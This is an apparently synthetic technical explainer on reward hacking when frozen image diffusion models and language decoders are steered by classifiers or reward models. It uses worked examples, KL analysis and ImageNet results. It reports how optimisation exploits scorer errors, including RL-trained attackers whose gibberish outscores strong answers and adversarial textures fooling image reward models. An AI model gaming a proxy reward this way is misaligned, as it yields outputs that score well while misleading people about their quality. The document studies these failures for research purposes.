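# Reward Hacking in Guided Image Diffusion and Language Decoding

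## How a frozen generator is steered by a learned score

Image generators and language models both build their outputs in many small steps, and a second network that scores what the generator is producing can influence those steps. A classifier might output the probability that a picture shows a dog; a reward model might predict how much a person would like an answer. Guidance means changing the generator's sampling steps so that its outputs score higher, without changing its weights. This lets a user control the outputs without retraining the generator. But the scoring network is also trained and makes errors, so a search for high scores may find outputs that it scores too highly instead of good ones.

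### From noise to image

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise a little at a time. To train one, engineers take a real image $x_0$, pick a random timestep $t$, draw random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and mix them:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_t$ goes from a slightly grainy picture to pure noise. The network takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and outputs an estimate of the noise $\epsilon$. The training loss is the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise. This is the simplified objective from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020).

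Sampling runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise $x_T$. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current image $x_t$, and that prediction is used to compute the mean $\mu$ of a Gaussian distribution over slightly cleaner images. The next image, $x_{t-1}$, is drawn from that Gaussian, and the process repeats until it reaches $x_0$ (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*). Sampling typically takes between 50 and 1000 steps, according to the tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

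The noise prediction can be converted into two other quantities, and guidance relies on both. One is an estimate of the finished image, usually written $\hat{x}_0$, which comes from subtracting the predicted noise from $x_t$ and rescaling. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats predicting the noise and predicting the clean image as mathematically equivalent. The estimate is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it is blurry early in sampling.

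The predicted noise can also be read in terms of the score function, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$, which is the gradient of the log probability density of noisy images. It gives the direction in pixel space that makes the current image more probable fastest. "Score" is a statistical term here, unrelated to rating quality. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) gives the relation as $\epsilon_\theta \approx -\sigma\,\nabla\log p$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level, so removing predicted noise moves the image towards more probable images. A classifier's gradient with respect to its input image is also a direction in pixel space, so a sampler can add it to the score.

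### One token at a time

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The decoding procedure picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Standard decoding never revises a token once it is picked.

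Steering a language model differs from steering a diffusion model in two ways. First, tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, so a gradient does not by itself identify a valid next token. Uehara and colleagues make the same point about diffusion over discrete symbols, where the expansion that justifies gradient guidance is technically invalid. Second, a diffusion model supplies $\hat{x}_0$, an estimate of the finished image, at every step, but a language model does not supply an estimate of its finished answer as it writes. Getting one requires training a separate predictor or having the model finish the text several times and scoring the results.

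### What the scorers output

An image classifier outputs a probability for each of its classes. Steering methods usually take the log-probability of the target class $y$, $\log p(y\mid x)$, as the score to raise.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Its training data are comparisons: a person looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the conventional loss, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

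$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_\ell)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_\ell$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. If the preferred response leads by 1 point, the model gives it a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a 3-point lead raises that to 95%. The loss depends only on this difference, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt would change nothing, and the absolute score means little. The loss also doesn't constrain the scores of responses unlike any in the comparisons.

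Bukharin and colleagues note that the annotated examples cover only part of what a generator can produce. To find responses outside that part, they trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that one reward model rated highly and another rated low. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Some of the successful responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. The top reward models tested in *reWordBench* (2025) were all brittle under much smaller changes too, including rewrites that should have preserved the meaning or the ranking of the responses.

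*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes image reward models as hypersensitive to high-frequency features, meaning fine texture. In its experiments, an existing gradient method ran for up to 30 steps against PickScore, a reward model trained on human preferences between images. Unnatural noise patterns appeared in the textured regions as the optimisation went on.

A reward model can give gibberish a high score, but finding such gibberish takes a search. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested the model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. Reference answers written by GPT-5 averaged +17.5, while sequences of random tokens averaged −3.4. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the score, passing its output through a fixed shuffle of the vocabulary so that the reward model received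 gibberish. This gibberish averaged +43.8, and all 800 test responses outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. The search had advantages that guidance lacks, because it changed the attacking model's weights, carried no penalty for straying from ordinary text, and used the shuffle to remove the bias toward natural language. The result therefore doesn't show whether a frozen generator under guidance ever gets near such inputs.

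### Telling exploitation from improvement

The proxy reward is the score that the steering method raises. The true reward is the quality people want, which experiments can only approximate with human ratings, answers known to be correct, or a stronger "gold" reward model treated as the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when steering raises the proxy reward through the proxy's errors while the true reward stalls or falls. An adversarial example is a single input that reveals one of these errors, such as a poor response that the reward model ranks above a good one.

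Every steering method has a guidance strength, a number that sets how strongly the criterion influences the output, such as a multiplier on a gradient, a weight on the reward, or a count of candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) uses this number to give a measurable definition of hacking. Hacking occurs when there is a threshold strength beyond which expected true reward is lower than it was at the threshold, even though proxy reward continues to rise. The range beyond that threshold is the region of overoptimization. An experimenter therefore has to plot both rewards over a range of strengths, because ugly pictures at a single strong setting prove little.

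Since true reward is expensive to measure, many experimenters use a held-out reward, a second scorer not used for steering. *Spectral Evolution Search* does this for images and calls it cross-reward evaluation. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) does it for text, guiding decoding with one reward model and evaluating the result with another. If the proxy rises and the held-out reward falls, exploitation is a likely explanation. If both rise, the evidence of real improvement is weaker than it looks, because two reward models trained on similar comparisons can share blind spots.

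Experimenters also want to know how far steering has moved the generator from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base distribution and $\pi$ the steered one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A method that kept only the best-scoring tenth of the base model's outputs, in their original proportions, would sit at $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. *MIRA* (2025), which proposes a steering method for text-to-image models, attributes reward hacking to exactly this kind of drift and connects it to images that stop matching their prompts. Drift is probably better read as a warning sign. A user who asks for something rare also moves the distribution a long way, and gets what they wanted.

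Outputs can also degrade when the reward has no errors to exploit. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) studied a toy case in which the data follow a Gaussian distribution and the reward is closeness to a chosen point. A shortcut common in practical samplers still pushed the outputs too far towards that point and bunched them too tightly. They call this reward hacking, using the term broadly for any loss of fidelity to what the generator learned. Under the narrower definition above, it is sampler error, a gap between the distribution a method aims at and the one it produces. Degraded images look much the same whether they come from reward hacking in the narrower sense or from sampler error, so readers have to infer the cause from the experiment's design. Extrapolating the generator's own predictions may also degrade images, with no reward model involved.

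### Image metrics that rest on a classifier

Most of the evidence on image generators comes from four metrics. The Inception Score uses a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The score is high when the classifier confidently assigns each generated image to one class and the images together cover many classes. It does not compare generated images with real ones, and Dhariwal and Nichol note that a model that memorised a small subset of the training data could still score well.

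The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does make that comparison. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, set out the calculation. It passes real and generated images through an ImageNet classifier called Inception-V3, records 2,048 numbers per image from the layer just before the class predictions, fits a Gaussian to each set and measures the distance between the two:

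$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) features, and a lower FID is better. FID combines realism and variety into one number, while precision and recall measure them separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the region real images occupy, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside the region generated images occupy. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), each region is a set of spheres around the images' feature vectors, with each sphere reaching to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. The vectors come from another image classifier, VGG-16.

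So one classifier may steer the generator and a closely related one may then grade the result. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed how far FID can fall without any change to the generator or its images. They generated 250,000 images, then optimised which of them to draw for a test set of 50,000, with lower FID as the only goal. FID fell by 66% on human faces, from 5.30 to 1.78, and by 72% on a set of places. Improvements that large should be visible, but the image grids showed no clear gain. When they recomputed the distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions rather than on ImageNet labels, the drops were only 4% and 11%. They suspected that using an ImageNet classifier in sampling could distort FID in a similar way. Ho and Salimans had the same worry about classifier guidance, asking whether it improves metrics such as FID only because it is an adversarial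 attack on classifiers.

Newer metrics partly address this. *TRIG* (2026), a paper on measuring texture realism, lists one, CMMD, that uses CLIP features instead of Inception features. Much of the evidence in the guidance literature still comes from FID and Inception Score, and a gain on either needs support from a measure that does not depend on ImageNet classification.

### Three routes into sampling

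A scorer trained on finished outputs is hard to use during sampling, when the output is still incomplete. A steering method therefore needs a value function, which predicts from an intermediate state how much reward the finished output will earn. Uehara and colleagues build their tutorial around value functions and treat the main steering methods as different ways to approximate sampling from the tilted distribution, which is the base distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. A popular shortcut for diffusion applies the reward model to $\hat{x}_0$, the estimate of the finished image, which takes little compute but is inexact. If a noisy image could still become either of two good pictures, $\hat{x}_0$ is a blend of them, and the reward of the blend can be far from the average reward of the pictures.

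The score, or the value predicted from it, can enter by its gradient. In classifier guidance the sampler computes the usual mean $\mu$ for the next, cleaner image and shifts it:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t),\ \Sigma\big)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step and $s$ is the guidance strength. This route requires a scorer that the sampler can differentiate.

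The score can also steer the generator by reweighting candidate steps. The generator proposes several next states, the value function rates each one, and the sampler keeps a candidate with probability proportional to $\exp(v/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the value and a smaller $\alpha$ means stronger steering. Some versions choose among the candidates for each sample separately. Others, known as sequential Monte Carlo or particle methods, run a batch of samples together, duplicating promising ones and dropping weak ones. Uehara and colleagues warn that under strong steering such a batch can collapse into copies of one sample. *VASR* (2026) classifies particle methods separately from search and value-based methods, but in both cases the score selects among candidates proposed by the generator.

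Best-of-n uses the score only after generation is complete. It draws $n$ outputs from the unmodified generator with the usual sampling procedure and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so it doesn't need a value function.

| Route | What the score changes | What the scorer must provide | Counterpart in language decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The mean of the next diffusion step | A derivative with respect to the unfinished image | Classifier or reward gradients applied during generation |
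| Reweighting | Which candidate step survives | A value for each unfinished candidate | Combining next-token probabilities with a reward or value |
| Selection | Which finished output the user receives | One score per finished output | Best-of-n over complete answers |

How the score steers the generator probably matters. A gradient can push an image in directions the generator would never have proposed, including ones that raise the score without adding anything a person would recognise. Best-of-n can only return samples the generator produced unaided, so an adversarial input has to turn up by chance before the reward model can pick it. Reweighting falls somewhere between, since the generator proposes every step but the choices compound over hundreds of steps.

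Selection can still exploit a scorer's errors. The FID experiment worked only by choosing among finished images, without changing any pixels. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most. With more candidates, the winner is more likely to be one whose proxy score overstates its quality. The remaining questions are whether stronger steering exploits the scorer's errors in practice on each route, and whether the gradient route does so sooner or worse than the others.

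## What stronger steering does to the target distribution

If the reward contains errors, the tilted distribution can be a bad target even when the sampler matches it exactly. It therefore helps to understand how the target changes as guidance strength rises before attributing poor results to the sampler.

### Where the exponential comes from

Let $p$ be the base distribution and $q$ the steered one. The aim is a high average reward without much drift, and a common way to write it is to choose the $q$ that maximises

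$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The guidance strength here is $\lambda$, and a larger $\lambda$ makes drift cheaper. Now define

$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[e^{\lambda r(x)}\big]$$

Solving this for $r(x)$ and substituting into the objective gives

$$J(q) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\lambda)\Big)$$

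The term $\log Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions match and positive otherwise. So the best choice is $q = p_\lambda$, the tilted distribution. Uehara and colleagues write this distribution with a temperature $\alpha = 1/\lambda$, and Khalaf and colleagues use the same target for language models.

If one output's reward is one point higher than another's, steering multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^\lambda$, which is 2.7 at $\lambda = 1$ and 148 at $\lambda = 5$. This factor is the same whether the extra point comes from better quality or a scoring error.

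### Classifier guidance has the same target

If the reward is a classifier's log-probability, $r(x) = \log p(y\mid x)$, then $e^{\lambda r(x)} = p(y\mid x)^\lambda$, and the target becomes $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^\lambda/Z$. At $\lambda = 1$, the target is the distribution of images of class $y$, by Bayes' rule.

Classifier guidance multiplies the classifier's gradient by a scale $s$. Dhariwal and Nichol point out that $s\,\nabla \log p(y\mid x)$ is the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)^s$, so guidance at scale $s$ targets $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s/Z$. The gradient scale therefore plays the same role as the reward weight $\lambda$. Suppose two dog pictures are equally likely under $p(x)$, but the classifier gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other, which looks odder, 0.45. Under the target distribution, the first is twice as likely as the second at $s = 1$ and 1,024 times as likely at $s = 10$. Unusual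 dogs become very rare, even though the classifier may have judged both pictures correctly.

A classifier's log-probability cannot exceed zero, which limits how much extra weight the target can give an exploit. At $s = 10$, an adversarial image with classifier probability 0.9999 gets only about 10% more weight than an ordinary photograph with probability 0.99, before accounting for the higher probability the base model gives the photograph. Most preference reward models have no such ceiling. If classifier guidance produces adversarial images, the exact target is therefore a less likely cause than it would be with an unbounded reward.

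### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

Best-of-n has no $\lambda$, but its KL divergence from the base model allows a comparison. Replace each output's proxy reward by its percentile $u$ among the base model's outputs. A single draw has a uniform percentile, and the best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. If there are no ties, the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

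Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, which many papers had treated as the exact KL divergence, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even with many draws, best-of-n can only return the better one every time, so its true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the $n$ draws rarely repeat. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to continuous outputs and gave conditions for equality, including a reward with a continuous distribution.

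Best-of-n can also make an output at most $n$ times as likely as before, because the output must be among the $n$ draws to be selected. This limit is stricter than the KL divergence alone implies. The tilted distribution instead multiplies an output's probability by $e^{\lambda r(x)}/Z$, which can be arbitrarily large if the reward is large enough.

### A worked example with one rare exploit

In a hypothetical example, a generator produces an ordinary output with probability 0.9999 and an exploit with probability 0.0001. An ordinary output's proxy reward equals its true reward, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An exploit has a proxy reward of 8 and a true reward of −2.

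Tilting a standard normal distribution by $e^{\lambda r}$ moves its mean to $\lambda$ and multiplies its total weight by $e^{\lambda^2/2}$. The ordinary outputs therefore have weight $0.9999\,e^{\lambda^2/2}$ and the exploit has weight $0.0001\,e^{8\lambda}$. If $w$ is the exploit's share of the total weight, the mean true reward is $(1-w)\lambda - 2w$.

At $\lambda = 1.25$ the weights are $0.9999 \times 2.184 = 2.184$ and $0.0001 \times 22{,}026 = 2.203$. The exploit's share is $2.203/4.387 = 0.502$, and mean true reward is $0.498 \times 1.25 - 2 \times 0.502 = -0.38$. The KL divergence equals $\lambda$ times mean proxy reward minus $\log Z$, or $1.25 \times 4.64 - 1.48 = 4.32$ nats. The same arithmetic at other strengths gives:

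| $\lambda$ | KL from base (nats) | Exploit's share | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 3.0% | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 15.3% | 2.07 | 0.54 |
| 1.25 | 4.32 | 50.2% | 4.64 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 9.10 | 99.2% | 7.95 | −1.97 |

True reward peaks at about 0.68, near $\lambda = 0.82$, and then falls while proxy reward keeps climbing. This overoptimization occurs with a perfect sampler. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of steering methods, the true-reward curve can take only a few shapes, one of which is a rise followed by a single fall.

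Best-of-203 has almost the same divergence from the base model as the tilt at $\lambda = 1.25$, since $\log 203 - 202/203 = 4.32$. It returns an exploit whenever the draws include one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9999^{203}$, or about 2%. The best of 203 ordinary outputs averages about 2.75, so mean true reward is about 2.7. The two methods therefore differ by about three points of true reward at nearly the same divergence.

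The tilted distribution does worse here because it optimizes the proxy reward more effectively. No other distribution at the same divergence has a higher mean proxy reward, and moving probability onto the exploit raises that mean the most for a given divergence. The tilted distribution reaches a mean proxy reward of 4.64, while best-of-203 reaches only about 2.9. Best-of-n also depends only on how samples rank by proxy reward. If the exploit's proxy reward were 80 instead of 8, best-of-n would behave exactly as before, but the tilt would give the exploit half the probability at $\lambda \approx 0.115$.

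This advantage depends on the exploit being rare. If one output in a hundred were an exploit, best-of-203 would return one 87% of the time. Even at the original exploit rate, best-of-$n$ fails if $n$ is large enough. Its mean true reward peaks at about 2.8 near $n = 600$ and drops to about 0.15 at $n = 10{,}000$, where best-of-$n$ returns an exploit 63% of the time.

### How the tail of the error matters

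The collapse in the example disappears if true reward $v$ keeps the same normal distribution but the proxy is $v$ plus an independent normal error with variance $\sigma^2$. Tilting by $e^{\lambda(v+\text{error})}$ then acts on the two parts separately, raising mean true reward to $\lambda$ and mean error to $\lambda\sigma^2$. Error may account for much of the proxy gain, but mean true reward keeps rising as $\lambda$ increases.

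The outcome depends partly on how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. The tail of a heavy-tailed distribution shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, $Z$ is infinite at every positive $\lambda$, so the tilted distribution does not exist. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty gives little protection in this case, because a steered distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward while its KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero.

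Their construction moves a small total probability $c/t$ onto outputs with reward above $t$, which raises the mean by roughly $c$ or more. Suppose $c = 10$ and the base model's chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. The KL divergence from the base model is then about 0.15 nats at $t = 1{,}000$ and about 0.0003 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. It shrinks because KL divergence averages the log of the probability ratio over the steered distribution, so a huge ratio on a tiny share of outputs adds little. If the chance were $e^{-t}$, the log ratio would grow about as fast as the share of outputs shrank, and the divergence would stay near 10 nats however large $t$ became. When true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, proxy reward can go to infinity this way while true reward ends up no better than the base model's.

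Selecting outputs by proxy reward can fail too. Kwa and colleagues also considered a method that keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is close to best-of-n with many draws. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns average true reward to the base average, because almost all the outputs that pass are ordinary ones with an extreme error. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, raising the threshold can increase average true reward without limit.

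These positive results require the proxy's error to be independent of true reward. In the worked example, the error never exceeds 10 points, so it is light-tailed, but true reward still collapses because the error occurs only on bad outputs. Kwa and colleagues give a milder case in which normally distributed errors occur only when true reward lies between −1 and 1. At a high enough threshold, nearly all the remaining outputs come from that band, so true reward cannot grow past 1. They think this kind of dependence explains why experimenters see overoptimization with reward models whose scores look light-tailed.

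The scores they measured mostly looked light-tailed. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave roughly normal rewards on 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, but the result was less clear on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. This kind of sampling can't rule out an exploit as rare as the one above, because 16,000 draws would contain only one or two examples, which would be easy to dismiss as outliers.

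Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made the proxy reward's tail heavier by raising each reward's absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This stretches the extremes without changing which of two responses scores higher. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on these rewards by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Scores from a stronger reward model, used only for evaluation, first rose and then collapsed as the trained model drifted. When they replaced KL with Rényi divergences, which penalise large probability ratios more heavily, the scores mostly rose and then levelled off. The experiment changed the model's weights, so it is indirect evidence about guidance, but it shows that the scale of a reward matters as well as its ranking, at least for methods that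 exponentiate or differentiate the reward. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it would pick the same outputs before and after the stretching.

Mroueh gives a bound that can be used as a rough check for outliers. If rewards under the base model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, no steering method can raise mean reward by more than $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For the ordinary outputs in the worked example, a KL divergence of 4.32 nats allows a gain of at most 2.94 points. The tilted distribution's proxy gain of 4.64 exceeds that limit, so something other than the ordinary outputs must be contributing to it.

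### Three causes of damage

So far the sampler has been perfect. Real samplers miss their target, and some methods degrade outputs with no reward model involved.

**Reward error** makes the tilted target itself bad. The clearest evidence is that true reward falls under exact sampling, as in the worked example. Exact sampling is rarely possible for images or long texts, but an experimenter can draw many samples from the base model and reweight them by $e^{\lambda r}$. If true reward in the reweighted samples falls as $\lambda$ rises, the reward is the cause, because this method uses no gradient or approximate value function.

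**Sampler error** arises in diffusion even when the classifier is perfect, because guidance has to act on noisy images. *Best-of-$N$ Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives the term that a sampler should add to the score at each noise level:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_0)}\mid x_t\big]$$

For a classifier at scale $s$, this means averaging $p(y\mid x_0)^s$ over the clean images that $x_t$ might become. Classifier guidance instead averages the probability first, then raises the result to the power $s$. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become an image that is clearly a dog or one that is clearly a cat. The correct average for "dog" is 0.5 at any scale, but at $s = 10$ classifier guidance uses $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. It therefore pushes much too hard away from noisy images whose class is still undecided.

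Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) isolate this error in *What does guidance do?* with a test case whose two classes occupy separate regions. Every clean image therefore belongs to a given class with probability exactly 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it, so the tilted target is the same at every positive scale. Yet they proved that, even with no classifier error, guided samples bunch up at the edge of the chosen region farthest from the other class as the scale grows.

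They also showed how guided samples can end up outside the region of real data. Under strong guidance, the sample first overshoots this region and then comes back. The diffusion model's predictions are least reliable outside the region, and in their construction a small prediction error is enough to stop the sample from returning.

To test for sampler error, an experimenter can hold the reward and $\lambda$ fixed and use more candidates or a better value function. If the damage shrinks, the sampler was causing it. Particle methods suit this test because their steering strength and number of candidates are separate settings, but they need many candidates. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that when high-reward outputs are rare under the base model, most particles land in low-reward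 regions and a few then receive nearly all the weight.

Sampler error can also hide reward error. In the worked example at $\lambda = 1.25$, suppose we draw only 64 outputs and pick one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, a method called soft best-of-n. More than 99% of the time the 64 draws contain no exploit, and mean true reward is about 1.2, compared with −0.38 under the exact target. When an exploit does appear, it gets about 99% of the selection probability. Drawing more candidates brings the method closer to its target but lowers mean true reward, which is a sign that the target is bad.

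**Extrapolation without a reward model** is the remaining cause. Classifier-free guidance pushes the generator's conditional prediction further away from its unconditional one. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows in a solvable model that this exaggerates features and reduces variety. Many text-to-image systems combine a reward gradient with classifier-free guidance. An experimenter can test for this cause by setting the reward gradient to zero and leaving the rest unchanged, because any damage that remains can't be reward hacking.

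A held-out reward alone does not distinguish these causes. If the proxy reward rises and the held-out reward falls, the target distribution may be bad, or the sampler may be producing outputs that are very unlikely under the target. The second explanation is a serious possibility when the sampler uses gradients.

### What a gradient can reach

Best-of-n needs about 700 billion draws to have an even chance of returning an output with base probability $10^{-12}$. A gradient can move the output distribution much further from the base model. In a diffusion step with a Gaussian of variance $\Sigma$, shifting the mean by one standard deviation in a single direction adds half a nat of KL divergence. This shift is tiny for a 256-by-256 colour image, which has almost 200,000 pixel values, all of them noisy. Over 250 steps, however, such shifts can add up to 125 nats. Best-of-n would need about $10^{55}$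 draws to reach the same divergence.

Kwa and colleagues searched for high-reward text with a gradient-guided method that swaps tokens to raise Starling's reward, regardless of how natural the text is. The best sequence had a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the base model, but its log-probability under Llama 7B-chat was about −1,340, so sampling would never find it. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the base model by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in mean reward. They report that selecting high-scoring outputs gains far more for the same divergence. The search was not exhaustive, and the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers shows that a reward model can have much larger errors far from ordinary text.

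The exact tilted distribution would hardly ever produce Kwa and colleagues' sequence, because a reward lead of 1.9 points makes up for 1,340 nats of improbability only if $\lambda$ is around 700. A guided sampler that produced the sequence at an ordinary strength would be exploiting an error in the reward, but it could do so only by missing its target distribution. Classifier guidance is suspected of combining these two failures, since the classifier has errors far from real images and the gradient may carry samples out to them.

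## Image classifiers trained on noisy images as guides

An ordinary image classifier learns from clean photographs, but for most of diffusion sampling the image is still largely noise. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) shows that classifiers trained without noise lose accuracy on such images and give unstable gradients. To avoid this, Dhariwal and Nichol added noise to ImageNet photographs on the same schedule as the diffusion model and trained a classifier to predict each photograph's label from the noisy image and its timestep. The classifier used the downsampling half of a diffusion model's architecture, with an output layer for the 1,000 classes.

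### How the gradient shifts each step

To produce an image of class $y$, the sampler should draw each new image from a distribution proportional to $p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,p(y\mid x_{t-1})$. The first factor is the diffusion model's usual Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$, and the second is the classifier's output. Exact sampling from this product is intractable, so Dhariwal and Nichol replace the classifier's log-probability near $\mu$ with a straight line:

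$$\log p(y\mid x) \approx \log p(y\mid \mu) + (x-\mu)^{\top} g, \qquad g = \nabla_x \log p(y\mid x)\big|_{x=\mu}$$

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic. Adding a linear term moves its peak without changing its width, so the product is again a Gaussian, with variance $\Sigma$ and mean $\mu + \Sigma g$. Multiplying the gradient by the scale $s$ gives the update $\mu + s\Sigma g$.

The sampler backpropagates through the classifier to get the gradient of the requested class's log-probability with respect to each pixel. The derivation takes this gradient at $\mu$, while the published algorithm takes it at the current image $x_t$, which makes little difference when steps are short. Deterministic samplers, which add no fresh noise, use the same gradient to adjust the predicted noise instead.

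The straight line is a good approximation only if the classifier's log-probability curves little across the width of the Gaussian. Dhariwal and Nichol justify this assumption by the large number of small steps, but a large scale weakens that justification. Suppose one pixel has a variance of 0.01 and a gradient of 5. At scale 1 the mean moves by 0.05, or half a standard deviation, but at scale 10 it moves by five standard deviations, well outside the region where the line was meant to be accurate.

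### Scale 1 and scale 10 on ImageNet

Dhariwal and Nichol tried guidance on two diffusion models at 256-by-256 resolution, a conditional model that already received the class label as an input and an unconditional model that did not.

| Diffusion model | Scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | none | 10.94 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
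| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

For the conditional model, raising the scale from 1 to 10 doubled FID, but Inception Score and precision kept rising. Only recall fell steeply, so the worse FID probably reflects lost variety more than lower image quality. Guidance from a perfect classifier would also reduce variety, because at scale 10 the tilted target gives almost no probability to unusual members of a class. BigGAN, a different type of image generator, shows a similar trade-off without a classifier gradient when its user narrows the range of its random inputs. The loss of recall is therefore weak evidence of exploitation.

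With the unconditional model at scale 1, the classifier gave the requested class a probability of around 50% on the final samples, but on visual inspection the samples did not match the class. A class picked at random from 1,000 would get 0.1% on average, so guidance had raised the proxy reward about 500-fold while producing almost nothing a person could recognise as the requested class. Taken alone, this result fits the narrow definition of reward hacking. But increasing the scale to 10 raised the probability to nearly 100% and made pictures requested as Pembroke Welsh corgis look much more like corgis, whereas overoptimization would have made the match worse.

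The theoretical prediction is also most precise at scale 1. By Bayes' rule, adding the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x_t)$ to the unconditional score gives exactly the score for class $y$ at every noise level. The sampler error that comes from raising an averaged probability to a power vanishes when the power is 1. More generally, Ho and Salimans state that guiding an unconditional model with weight $w+1$ should match guiding a conditional model with weight $w$. The unconditional model at scale 1 should therefore perform like the conditional model without guidance, but their FIDs were 33.03 and 10.94, respectively.

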